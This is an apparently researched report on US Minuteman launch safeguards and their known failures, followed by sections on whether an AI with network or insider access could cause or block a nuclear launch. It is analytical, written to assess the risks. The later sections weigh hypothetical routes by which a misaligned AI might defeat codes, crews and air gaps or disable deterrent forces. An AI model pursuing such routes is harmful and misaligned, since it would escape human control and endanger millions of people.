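The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos. Their warheads are already mounted, so only the codes, the crews and the equipment connecting the crews to the silos can prevent a wrongful launch. The crews, like the officers in Perimeter's bunker, know little beyond what that equipment shows them. The Air Force plans to replace the missile with Sentinel, but the present arrangement dates from the 1960s.

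### Fifty missiles and five crews

The Air Force organizes the missiles in squadrons of fifty, each run by five launch control centers. A crew normally watches ten missiles, but buried cables connect all five centers to all fifty silos, so any crew can take over the others' missiles. Blair, who served in Montana in the early 1970s, was responsible for ten missiles and had backup responsibility for forty more, according to *Bruce Blair*, a National Park Service biographical page with interviews.

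The launch control centers take turns sending electronic queries to the missiles, and the replies show the crews whether each missile is working. Alarms on the same network report break-ins at the silos.

To launch, a crew first has to "enable", or unlock, the missiles, and then two different launch control centers have to command the launch. The Air Force described this procedure in a 2014 reply to Congress and added that the centers don't store the codes, according to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog. Officers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming gave a reporter a similar description in 1988. A crew could use its keys only after dialing the right code, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers*.

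Crews can also use the network to stop a launch. Blair explained in a November 2010 Time article, *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, that a missile waits for a while before acting on an illicit launch command, and crews can cancel the command during that time. According to the 1988 report, an airborne command post could also override a launch command.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the command and cancels it. Otherwise, Blair wrote, the missile accepts the command and launches. This is probably a consequence of the always/never rule. In a nuclear war, an enemy might have destroyed most of a squadron's control centers, and a missile that needed approval from all of them might never launch. As a result, if the monitoring equipment fails and crews can't see their missiles, they also can't veto a launch.

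### The eight zeroes

In his best-known accusation, Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, had quietly set the unlock code to eight zeroes so that the code could not delay a wartime launch. The checklist he used as a launch officer required crews to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialed in any other digit. He said the code stayed at zeroes until 1977.

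Blair had raised this with Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s. McNamara said he had personally made sure the Air Force installed the locks. When Blair told him that everyone knew the combination, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". The Air Force had installed the locks, but in a way that defeated their purpose. If Blair reported the conversation accurately, McNamara was wrong for years about a safeguard he considered essential.

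The story is plausible because the command prioritized launching quickly and reliably. Blair recalled that a crew could decode an order, fetch the keys and codes from the safe and fire its missiles within 60 seconds. Waiting for a number from headquarters would have added a step that might fail. Kennedy's 1962 memorandum on locks covered weapons for NATO, not missiles based in the United States, so the command could ignore its reasoning without disobeying it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) accordingly describes Blair as complaining that the command breached the memorandum's spirit.

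The claim received wide press coverage in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeroes "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM". Blair called the reply misleading at best.

Blair (2015) then published a rebuttal based on the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 technical manual, the code switches on the unlocking panel were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist in the same manual had no step for entering a code, and a crew member unlocked the missiles by turning one switch. Blair found the first mention of an unlock code in a manual dated March 1978.

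He also quoted the Strategic Air Command's declassified official history for 1977. The command wanted to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on watch. To make that safe, it decided to end the control centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the unlock code from them. From then on, crews would receive the code only in the emergency action message that ordered a launch.

This history is the best evidence in the dispute, because the command's own historians wrote it decades before Congress asked. It shows that until 1977 crews already had what they needed to unlock their missiles, but the passage Blair quoted does not mention zeroes. The evidence for the zeroes is the 1973 manual, which gives them as the normal setting, and Blair's recollection that crews left the switches there during a launch.

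The Air Force's denial might be literally true. The 1973 manual refers to a "secure code" that became available when the crew turned the switch. If the equipment supplied a stored code and the row of zeroes was only a resting position, then eight zeroes was never the code. But the crew could still have unlocked the missiles without hearing from anyone outside, which was what Blair objected to.

The two-person rule still applied during those years, and the crew had to turn its keys. But the missiles had no technical barrier to stop a group of officers who agreed to launch without orders. No evidence has emerged that any group tried.

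Concern about rogue crews was only one reason for the change. In 2004 Blair stressed his own campaign, which included letters to the Air Force and a 1977 article with Garry Brewer on terrorist threats to nuclear weapons. By 2015 he attributed the change to cost-cutting. The command wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let officers nap. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty anyway, in violation of the two-person rule. On this account, the coded lock was meant to make up for the weaker human check.

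The Associated Press reported in *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) that the Air Force had disciplined four launch officers that year for opening the blast door of their control center while a crewmate slept. The door protects the center against intruders when only one officer is awake. The outside code was still in place, but these officers had weakened two other protections, the closed door and the presence of a second alert officer.

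### The armored car on the silo

On 10 January 1984, a Warren crew received signals suggesting that a missile with three nuclear warheads near the Nebraska-Wyoming border was about to launch itself. Officers sent a team to park an armored car on top of the silo.

A Minuteman launch begins with explosive charges that throw the heavy silo door aside. A Strategic Air Command spokesman said the door would move so fast that an armored car parked on it would hang in the air for an instant, then drop into the silo and block the missile. He conceded that nobody had tested this. The command had briefly announced the fault fifteen days after it happened, but the use of the armored car became public only in October 1987, through a Wyoming newspaper and the Associated Press' *Armored Car Use to Block Missile Told* (1987).

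The Air Force traced the problem to the missile's guidance unit. When these units wear out, the crew normally sees a fault report and technicians replace the part. This time the failing unit set off some of the signals that appear during a launch, but in the wrong order. The spokesman said the crew knew the missile was not going through the steps of a real launch, and that there was "absolutely no way" it could have launched by accident. The car was an added precaution.

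Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT read the incident differently in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, arguing that the Air Force had a procedure for parking vehicles on silos because it understood that the risk of an inadvertent launch was not zero. Blair said security teams had done this several times during the Cold War, sometimes because of false indications in the control centers.

Blair also found an early sign that the designers took the danger seriously. The 1962 manual for the first Minuteman crews describes an alarm after which about half the conditions for launch had been met, so one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. Crews could prevent this for less than three hours by recalibrating the missile. That is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's assurance in 1962, as Blair reported it, that the new missile was perfectly safe. But the manual describes 1962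 equipment, and the Air Force had replaced that missile by 1984.

The use of the armored car shows that officers were not willing to rely on the crew's reading of the signals alone. It isn't evidence that the missile came close to launching, and nobody has produced evidence that any lock or code failed. Instead, equipment meant to reveal a wrongful launch falsely indicated to the crew that one was happening. The crew could recognize the error because the signals came in the wrong order, but a more convincing set of false signals would have been harder to dismiss.

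### Wyoming, 23 October 2010

The most serious monitoring failure on the public record began early one Saturday at the same base, when crews of the 319th Missile Squadron lost reliable contact with their fifty missiles nearly all at once. Those missiles made up one-ninth of the American land-based force at the time. Shortly before 2 a.m., a lieutenant telephoned a remote command center and said that the crew had "no idea what's happening right now", according to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*.

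A single control center had caused the trouble by sending its queries out of turn. Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, spokesman for the command in charge of the missiles, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was like fifty people trying to talk on one walkie-talkie frequency. The crews received information they could not verify and error messages, including "launch facility down", the Air Force's term for a silo that has dropped out of contact.

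The crews took about 45 minutes to find the faulty center and isolate it. They moved control of all fifty missiles to one center, and most of the others rejoined the network soon afterward. The faulty center stayed offline so that technicians could study it. Meanwhile, security teams spent several hours visiting every silo to check that nobody had broken in.

Officials notified the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defense secretary and President Obama. They did not disclose the incident publicly until the following Tuesday, after The Atlantic had reported it.

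In the Pentagon's report of the incident, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), Thomas said that the public had never been in danger and that nothing pointed to a malicious cause. Backup systems had worked throughout, and an airborne launch control center could have taken over if the president had ordered a launch. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010), officials said that the missiles could not have launched accidentally.

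Officials were less consistent about how serious the incident was. Danger Room's *Communication With 50 Nuke Missiles Dropped in ICBM Snafu* (2010) quotes an Air Force official calling it a "significant disruption of service", but a Pentagon spokesman told reporters the next day that it was "not a significant disruption". An administration official told The Atlantic that everything had "worked as planned". *Out of Control* (2010), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, criticized that remark.

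Accounts also conflict about whether the Air Force could still monitor the missiles' security. An Air Force spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that personnel could do so throughout, and Danger Room reported that backup systems elsewhere on the base made this possible. The Atlantic's sources said that intrusion alarms and the alarms that detect the removal of a warhead had stopped working. John Noonan, a former launch officer at Warren, said there had been "no security situational awareness" around the missiles for 45 minutes.

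Both accounts might be partly right. The base could have kept some view of the sites through other systems while the launch crews lost theirs. But commanders sent people to all fifty silos, which suggests they did not think the remaining remote information was good enough.

People in Washington argued mostly about whether the missiles could still have been fired. The Senate was about to consider the New START treaty, and some Republicans cited the outage as a reason to reject it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* responded that the incident had not affected the country's security. Noonan, who worried about the treaty's effects, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer* that the outage revealed "a very serious reliability issue".

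Blair thought they should all have been worrying about the "never" half of the always/never rule. In his Time article, he argued that the safeguards against unauthorized launch had been compromised for most of an hour because the control centers could no longer detect or cancel a wrongful command. If someone had sent one just before or during the outage, the missiles would have launched after a waiting period in which no crew could cancel the command.

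Blair called this a "remote, worst-case scenario" and acknowledged that the Pentagon dismissed it. A rogue crew or an intruder would have had to send a launch command that the missiles recognized, at about the time a circuit failed. The sender would also have needed the unlock codes, which since 1977 had come from outside the control centers. Blair accepted that the military normally guarded these codes closely, but said people had mishandled them, for example in 1993, when unauthorized people aboard an airborne command post had access to the codebook.

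The security teams could not have made up for the loss. They can insert a safety pin that physically prevents a missile from launching, but someone has to drive to each silo to do it. Blair said they could not have finished before the missiles' built-in delay ran out. The Air Force's own statement that the inspections took several hours supports him.

The official account and Blair's do not contradict each other. Air Force officials said that nobody had attempted a launch and that a broken circuit could not cause one. Blair said that if somebody had attempted one, the crews could not have stopped it. The officials did not explain publicly whether some other system could have canceled a launch command during those 45 minutes. If the airborne command post could have done so, as the 1988 report suggests, a safeguard remained, but only if an aircraft was in position and its crew knew that something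 was wrong.

The outage also undermines the common assumption that backups fail independently. Noonan said he had seen three or four missiles lose contact in about 300 shifts. Each crew watched ten missiles, so a given missile had roughly a one in a thousand chance of losing contact during a shift. If missiles failed independently, two particular missiles would both lose contact in the same shift about once in a million shifts, and all fifty would essentially never do so. All fifty lost contact because they shared a network. The five control centers were supposed to back each other up, but one of them could disrupt the communications of the other four. Noonan said the Air Force's plans for individual broken missiles were "wholly inadequate" for this common-cause failure.

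### A circuit card an eighth of an inch out of place

General Frank Klotz, who led the command responsible for the missiles, set up a review board to find the cause and recommend changes. Early in the inquiry he said that equipment in one control center had probably malfunctioned, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*.

The investigators reported on 15 November 2010 that technicians had replaced a circuit card in a control center's computer and left it an eighth of an inch short of fully seated. Their finding became public only in December 2013. According to Burns (2013), in *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*, the partly seated card jammed communications between all five centers and the missiles.

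The investigators wrote that the scenario "sounded very familiar". The same thing had happened in 1998, and the Air Force had never carried out some of the recommendations made then. One was to lay a straightedge across the tops of the cards after replacing any of them, to check that they were level. The investigators thought this check might have prevented the 2010 outage completely.

This finding is more troubling than a broken part would have been, because the Air Force had known about the problem for twelve years and had a remedy that cost almost nothing. It also fits a wider pattern of leaving known problems unfixed. After the Air Force flew nuclear warheads from Minot by mistake in 2007, the Pentagon discovered that four fuses for ballistic missile warheads had also been mistakenly shipped to Taiwan. An internal report concluded that the Air Force had known for more than a decade that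 its nuclear standards were declining but had not effectively corrected the problem. The defense secretary dismissed the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general in 2008, two years before the Wyoming outage.

The finding also largely rules out sabotage, but the crews could not have known that during the outage. A misplaced card and a deliberate attack on the network might have looked much the same on their screens, and telling them apart took an inspection of fifty silos and a technical investigation.

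### What the later reviews reportedly found

According to Blair, Obama was not satisfied with the explanation and ordered investigators to look for similar weaknesses. In a 2017 opinion article, also published by Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, Blair wrote that officials involved in the investigation had told him the Minuteman silos had internet connections. Hackers could have used these to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. He wrote that the government had since fixed the problem.

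This weakness could have prevented an authorized launch, but nothing in Blair's account suggests that anyone could have used those connections to send a launch order.

If true, the finding still contradicts Futter's judgment that nuclear networks were almost certainly air-gapped. Blair did not explain what the connections were for or how directly they led to the missiles, so they may have run through maintenance or support systems rather than launch control itself. The distinction might not matter to an intruder if the connections reached the guidance equipment.

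Blair also raised questions about the security of the cables and of the backup radio system that connects the missiles to the airborne command post. He presented these as matters to investigate, not findings. In the same article, he described a 1990s weakness in the radio orders sent to submarines.

No public government report appears to confirm or dispute what he wrote about the silos, and the only official evidence is indirect. The Biden administration said in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that it maintained "rigorous procedural and technical safeguards" against accidental and unauthorized launch. The Bush administration had used almost the same language in 2002, eight years before the Wyoming outage, so the wording probably does not reflect the findings of any particular investigation.

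### Missing barriers and missing information

Of these cases, only setting the unlock code to eight zeroes removed a barrier in the strict sense. For about fifteen years, until 1977, nothing technical prevented officers willing to cooperate from unlocking the missiles. The weakness caused no alarm at the time because it produced no error messages and the people who knew about it considered it normal. The Wyoming outage, by contrast, lasted 45 minutes and was reported to the president within days.

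The 1984 fault gave the crew false information but did not affect the locks. The 2010 outage deprived crews of information, and it probably also suspended one safeguard, because a crew can't cancel a command it doesn't know about. The outside code still protected the missiles. If the same card had come loose in 1975, before that code existed, a rogue crew would have faced much weaker safeguards. The Strategic Air Command added the code lock so that its officers could nap, and it was one of the main reasons the 2010 outage was not more dangerous.

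None of the public cases ended in an unauthorized launch, partly because a launch requires a particular sequence of coded commands, which a worn-out guidance unit or a loose circuit card is very unlikely to produce by chance. A missile that loses contact with its crews and receives no command does not launch.

Launch control has had many chance faults, but no attempt at an unauthorized launch or other deliberate attack on the system is publicly known. A person or an AI seeking an unauthorized launch could wait for an outage or try to cause one, and could prepare the other steps beforehand. The record is good evidence that ordinary faults don't cause Minuteman missiles to launch, but much weaker evidence about how well the system would withstand an intelligent opponent.

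The public record is also incomplete. The press did not report the armored car incident for nearly four years, or the cause of the Wyoming outage for three. Blair cited a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, or about 300 a year. They ranged from equipment failures to intentional violations of safety rules. The count does not show how many were serious, and a less safe service could have a lower count if it reported fewer of its incidents.

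### How much depends on Bruce Blair

Most of the case against Minuteman's safeguards comes from Blair, a veteran of the missile force who died in 2020. In the early 1980s, after leaving the force, he directed a study of nuclear command for a research office of Congress. The Pentagon judged his draft too sensitive even for Congress and destroyed every copy. He later won a MacArthur Fellowship for his work on the dangers of nuclear command systems and served on a State Department advisory board.

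Blair was also a campaigner who co-founded Global Zero, which seeks to eliminate nuclear weapons, and used the Wyoming outage to argue for taking missiles off high alert. Peter Huessy, a consultant who supports land-based missiles, has questioned Blair's reliability. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, Huessy wrote that Blair had once claimed he could have launched American missiles alone and withdrew the claim after criticism. Huessy gave no source for this. He also has an interest in the outcome, as does the Air Force, which operates the missiles and vouches for them.

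Blair's accounts changed in emphasis. In 2010 he explained that the missiles would wait before acting on a wrongful command and that an intruder would need unlock codes. In 2017 he wrote that the missiles were designed to fire "instantly" on receiving a short stream of code, whatever its source, and mentioned neither the delay nor the unlock codes. On its own, the 2017 article makes the missiles seem much easier to launch than his 2010 account did.

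Some of Blair's claims are better supported by other evidence than others. The Air Force's own history independently shows that crews held the unlock code until 1977, and Associated Press reports independently establish the incidents with the armored car and the misplaced card. The claim that nobody could have canceled a launch in 2010 relies mainly on Blair's knowledge of how the missiles work, though Noonan and The Atlantic's sources agree that the crews could no longer monitor them. Blair is the only source for the report of internet connections at the silos, which he attributed to unnamed officials.

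## Could an AI that had penetrated military networks cause a launch?

Nothing on the public record suggests that an AI working only through computer networks could launch an American nuclear missile today, though it might be able to prevent a launch. To cause one, it would have to get into networks that the military keeps separate from the internet and send an order that crews accepted as genuine. The crews would then have to turn their keys, unless the AI found a way to bypass that step. The 2010 outage in Wyoming and the other Minuteman faults were accidental, so they are weak evidence of how well these safeguards would withstand a deliberate attack.

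The AI considered here has only network access and no knowing help from anyone inside. Most of the equipment in its way is old, although AI is already entering nuclear systems, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*.

### Getting into the nuclear networks

If the networks that carry launch orders are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, an AI that had taken over the Pentagon's email or a supplier's payroll could not reach them from there. Futter judged in 2016 that nuclear networks almost certainly were air-gapped. Unal wrote in *Cyber Armageddon* (2018), an article for the British research institute Chatham House, that attacking nuclear weapons systems would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities". An attacker would need virtual or physical access to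 closed networks, and could get it only by exploiting a range of weaknesses, such as poor design or a compromised supplier.

Air gaps fail because people have to carry things across them, including software updates and spare parts. In 2008, for example, an infected drive let a foreign intelligence agency into classified American systems. In his Gulf News article, Blair warned that the United States buys much of the hardware and software for critical networks from commercial suppliers, so it might arrive with malicious code in it. He thought the risk would grow sharply if an insider shared a password or plugged in an infected drive, even unwittingly. He also reported internet connections at the missile silos. If he was right, the failure there was different, because the silos were less isolated than people assumed.

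An AI would lose much of what makes it dangerous if it crossed a gap in these ways. The most capable models run on racks of specialized chips, so the computers in a launch control center could not run one. The AI would have to send a small program, written in advance for equipment it had probably never examined. If something unexpected happened, the AI could not correct the program, and it might never learn whether the program had arrived. An insider could relay information back, but then the AI would no longer be working through networks alone.

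The age of the equipment also limits what an intruder could do. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment. Missiles use microprocessors for tasks such as guidance, but they can operate with 1950s technology. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the weapons "are not networked" and "cannot be directly hacked".

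That description fits a bomb in a vault or a submarine under the ocean better than it fits the Minuteman, because buried cables connect Minuteman missiles to their control centers. The cables form a closed network, but one misplaced circuit card disrupted it in 2010.

Old equipment isn't necessarily well defended, either. Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, note that states first developed these systems when computing was new, and that designers gave little thought to malicious intruders. The equipment may therefore have few entry points but little protection against an intruder who finds one.

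Unal's phrase about state-level capabilities is less reassuring if AI can supply hacking skills that only a few governments could assemble in 2018. But a state also brings agents and front companies to such an attack, and has time to place equipment with a supplier and wait for it to be installed. An AI would have to hire or deceive people to do that work.

### Sending a false order

An AI that got into a network carrying launch orders could stop a real order, by blocking, delaying or garbling it, much more easily than it could send a false order that crews would obey. Even with access to the radio network, it would still lack the codes that crews check and the code that unlocks a Minuteman missile.

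However, the officers who prepare a real order use the genuine codes, so an intruder who reached their systems might be able to send a message that no crew could tell from a real one. The government doesn't publish the details of how it protects those systems, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult this would be.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, calls this kind of protection "integrity of command" and recommends it as a model for controlling military AI. It uses cryptographic authentication and well-defended communications to ensure that forces act only on genuine orders. Torges observes that governments have good reason to maintain it, because it protects the commander's own control. They are less enthusiastic about checks on the commander's decisions.

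The nearest known precedent for a false order is a firewall breach that, according to Blair, the Pentagon discovered in the mid-1990s. The breach could have let outside hackers take control of a radio transmitter in Maine that the Navy used to send launch orders to Trident missile submarines patrolling the Atlantic. The Navy responded by redesigning its procedures so that crews would never accept a launch order that came "out of the blue" unless they could verify it through a second source.

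Blair said he learned this from interviews with military officials, but he did not name them or cite a document. He did not claim that any hacker had used the weakness, or explain whether control of the transmitter would have been enough to cause a launch. Crews should have rejected any order a hacker sent without the authentication codes. If the Navy changed its procedures anyway, some officials presumably doubted that the codes would stop every false order.

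They may have been concerned because some submarines lacked a coded control device until 1997. A crew that believed a false order could therefore have launched without a code from ashore. Today a false order would also have to contain that code.

Checking with a second source is a good defense against an intruder who controls one transmitter, as long as the two sources don't share a weakness. But it gives an intruder another way to prevent a genuine launch, by silencing the second source. Blair's wording also suggests that the rule is strictest in peacetime. An order sent during a war would not come out of the blue, and a crew might be more willing to believe it.

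### Keys, cables and crews

Software can't turn the keys in a Minuteman launch control center. An AI could try to deceive the four officers normally needed for a launch, but it would also need the codes.

The keys are in the control center, however, and the missiles are miles away at the other end of a cable. Blair wrote that the missiles are "indifferent" to where a launch code comes from. If so, a valid command that entered the network beyond the control center would work without anyone turning a key. He did not claim that anyone had found a way to send such a command.

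An intruder on the cable would still need the unlock code and launch commands that the missiles recognized. Other crews in the squadron could cancel a command if they noticed it in time. A launch that bypassed the keys would therefore require, at the same time, access to the cable, stolen codes and crews that could not see what was happening. In 2010 the crews could not see their missiles for about 45 minutes, but there is no sign that anyone had the codes or was on the cable.

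A submerged submarine has no cable to attack. An AI in the networks ashore could send it messages, but the crew would have to believe them. The United States does not normally keep its bombers loaded with nuclear weapons, so an AI would have to deceive ground staff into loading them before a false order to a flight crew could cause a launch.

Outside the United States, the most effective barrier may be storing warheads apart from their launchers. Most Chinese, Indian and Pakistani warheads would not be on a missile if a false order arrived. Outsiders know much less about these countries' networks. Unal and Lewis found some public information on American systems but very little on those of other nuclear states, according to Professional Security, a British trade magazine. Secrecy may make those systems harder to attack, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are secure.

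### The warhead and the agency that builds it

An AI that had penetrated military networks would be least able to cause the last step, detonation, because no network reaches a bomb in a vault. The more realistic danger is that an AI could interfere with a warhead before the military receives it, through the computers used to design and build it.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs those laboratories and factories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed their cybersecurity twice in recent years. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) examined whether NNSA and its seven site contractors followed six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously. The results differed across three kinds of system.

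| Systems | What GAO found in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computers, including those used for weapons design | NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices, and its contractors three |
| Factory equipment and building controls | NNSA had fully adopted none |
| Computing inside weapons or in contact with them | NNSA had adopted most, but had no strategy for threats specific to weapons |

The auditors also found that three of the seven contractors did not think their contracts required them to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity. Subcontractors hold sensitive information and might be easier for an intruder to reach than a weapons laboratory. GAO made nine recommendations and has since closed all of them as implemented, citing steps that NNSA took up to September 2024. The 2022 findings are therefore out of date, although a new strategy document does not prove that the systems it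 covers are secure.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that NNSA estimated its sites might have hundreds of thousands of factory and industrial control systems, and was at a very early stage of listing them. One of its main steps was to have each site assess a single system or component as a learning exercise. NNSA had no estimate of the number of computing systems inside weapons or in contact with them, but officials said there were fewer of these.

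NNSA officials also told the auditors that existing warheads generally contain little vulnerable computing because they are old. New designs due to enter service after 2030 may contain more. This assessment came from preliminary reviews by the agency responsible for the weapons, but it is consistent with Goldstein and Salib's point about simple technology.

More recent evidence covers only unclassified systems. The Energy Department's inspector general reviewed 29 locations between January 2024 and May 2025. According to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, the sites had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations. The 44 still open concerned areas such as access management, continuous monitoring and security training. An intruder on an unclassified network would be far from gaining access to a warhead, but might find information about the people and suppliers who work on warheads.

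Even the worst of these findings is little evidence about whether an intruder could launch a missile. NNSA builds and maintains warheads, while the armed forces run the launch systems, which these audits did not examine. Weak security at a factory or a subcontractor would mainly help an intruder steal designs or sabotage a component so that a weapon failed.

Chatham House researchers studied the whole system, though without an auditor's access. They listed human error, system failures, design flaws and the supply chain as common weaknesses. According to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons cyber attack risk relatively high says report*, they also wrote that an attacker could manipulate data, jam communications or send counterfeit signals to affect a launch decision. These attacks could interfere with communications and decisions, but none would by itself operate a missile.

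A group that NTI convened in 2016, which included high-level former officials, concluded that the United States would have to change its nuclear policy and forces to deal with cyber threats. It also recommended reviewing how vulnerable the weapons were to combined physical and cyber attacks. Combined attacks matter here because an AI that could hire or deceive a few people could gain physical access through them.

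### What RAND did and did not find

For the 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's researchers explored several ways that AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons and "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

The finding is about extinction, which would be much harder to cause than a launch. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, explained in Scientific American that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too many people, too spread out, for the explosions to hit everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. This reasoning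 would hold even if nuclear weapons had no locks, so it isn't evidence that the locks work.

The three routes to nuclear use that RAND described are more relevant. A government might put AI into the decision chain, an AI might deceive officials with propaganda or falsified technical data, or an AI might gain unauthorized control of nuclear weapons. RAND linked the third route to a future in which nuclear safeguards had become weak, and expected the AI to work through computer connections rather than physical ones. This implies some confidence in present safeguards, but RAND was judging scenarios, and the published summaries describe no test of any nuclear system.

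Critics who worry about AI taking power replied that a conqueror rarely needs to kill everyone. A few nuclear explosions, or a convincing threat of them, might be enough to make governments give in. They also objected that RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves. By the critics' account, the full report treats deceiving officials and taking unauthorized control of weapons as serious risks, and sets them aside only because a nuclear winter probably would not cause extinction. A defender of the study answered that RAND had deliberately asked a narrow question, and that even a very intelligent AI would have limited tools.

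Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. RAND's conclusion about extinction does not rule out an AI causing a launch. In their scenarios, the critics assume that an AI could get control of some weapons, or at least convince governments that it had, but they do not explain how it would get past the codes and crews.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that no political leader would let a machine make the most important decision of the leader's life. This may be true, but it doesn't cover an AI that has broken into military networks, since such an AI doesn't need a leader to give it the decision.

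### Why it is easier to stop a launch than to cause one

A missile launches only if many things go right, so an intruder can prevent a launch by making just one of them go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that causing a launch means defeating five independent safeguards, and that the intruder has a one in ten chance of defeating each. The chance of causing a launch is then one in 100,000. If the missile also needs five components to work, and the intruder has an independent one in ten chance of breaking each, the chance of preventing a launch is about 41 percent.

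The independence of the safeguards matters as much as the independence of two launch officers. If a single compromise defeated three of the five safeguards together, the chance of causing a launch would rise to one in 1,000. To prevent this, Torges recommends "containment", which means limiting how much of a force any one point can reach and avoiding shared weaknesses. The separate keys, codes and crews do this fairly well for launch, but the Wyoming outage showed that the communications linking them were less well contained.

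The documented cases fit the same pattern. For instance, the weakness that Blair reported at the silos could have disabled the missiles. A study by Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) for the Nuclear Threat Initiative lists new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces and new pathways to nuclear use as separate risks of commercial technology. An AI could make nuclear forces more vulnerable without getting any closer to launching a weapon itself.

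Stopping one missile is still very different from disabling an arsenal. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think a cyberattack is the most plausible way to block a country's retaliation, because the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are easier to reach than a command bunker 700 meters underground (podcast interview, 80000_Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*). They also think those networks probably have exploitable weaknesses.

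They question what such an attack would achieve. It might only delay retaliation, though a delay could give an attacker time to destroy mobile launchers and submarines. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real network without risking nuclear war, so it couldn't be sure the attack would work. Even a 95 percent success rate would leave a country like China with about 31 of its roughly 620 warheads, enough to do enormous damage.

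This uncertainty restrains a government because any weapons that survived would be aimed at its own cities. It might not restrain a misaligned AI whose goals did not depend on any cities surviving. Such an AI might also have aims that don't require disabling every weapon, such as keeping a state from using some of them or creating confusion between two states.

Disabling attacks can also increase the danger of a launch. Blair warned that a cyberattack might unintentionally weaken another country's safeguards against unauthorized launch. In Russia, cutting off contact with the leadership would meet one of the conditions for a launch through Perimeter, once somebody has switched it on. A British submarine commander who lost contact with home would eventually have to decide whether to open the prime minister's letter.

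Governments could make this problem much worse in trying to protect themselves. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state afraid of losing its arsenal to AI might give more commanders the authority to launch, or adopt an automatic system that fires unless it receives a coded signal at regular intervals. An intruder could cause such a system to launch by blocking the signal, without forging an order, stealing a code or deceiving a crew.

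## Could an AI trusted with insider access defeat the safeguards?

AI models do some jobs inside the American nuclear enterprise, but none of the publicly known ones gives them launch codes or control of a weapon. Still, an AI with such a job would not have to cross an air gap, as an outside intruder would, and it could run at full capability on the government's own supercomputers instead of sending a small program into unfamiliar equipment. The harm it could do would depend on its tasks and on who checked the results.

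### Where the models already run

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for unclassified work, in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced that more than 1.3 million people had used the platform and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. By July the platform had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. ChatGPT joined the platform on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

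In the same May announcement, the department said that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, would put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The agreements cover networks that handle secret data and, according to Breaking Defense (2026), the most highly classified systems as well. Anthropic, another leading AI company, is not among the eight. It had been in a contract dispute with the department over ethical limits on AI in warfare and surveillance (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*, 2026). The announcement neither includes nuclear weapons nor rules them out.

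The weapons laboratories started earlier. In August 2025 NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that had moved to a classified network. Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine for work that includes studying how plutonium ages. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) launched a cloud service, built with Amazon, that can process secret nuclear weapons data. The agency wants it to connect the laboratories, factories and other sites, and to host AI work.

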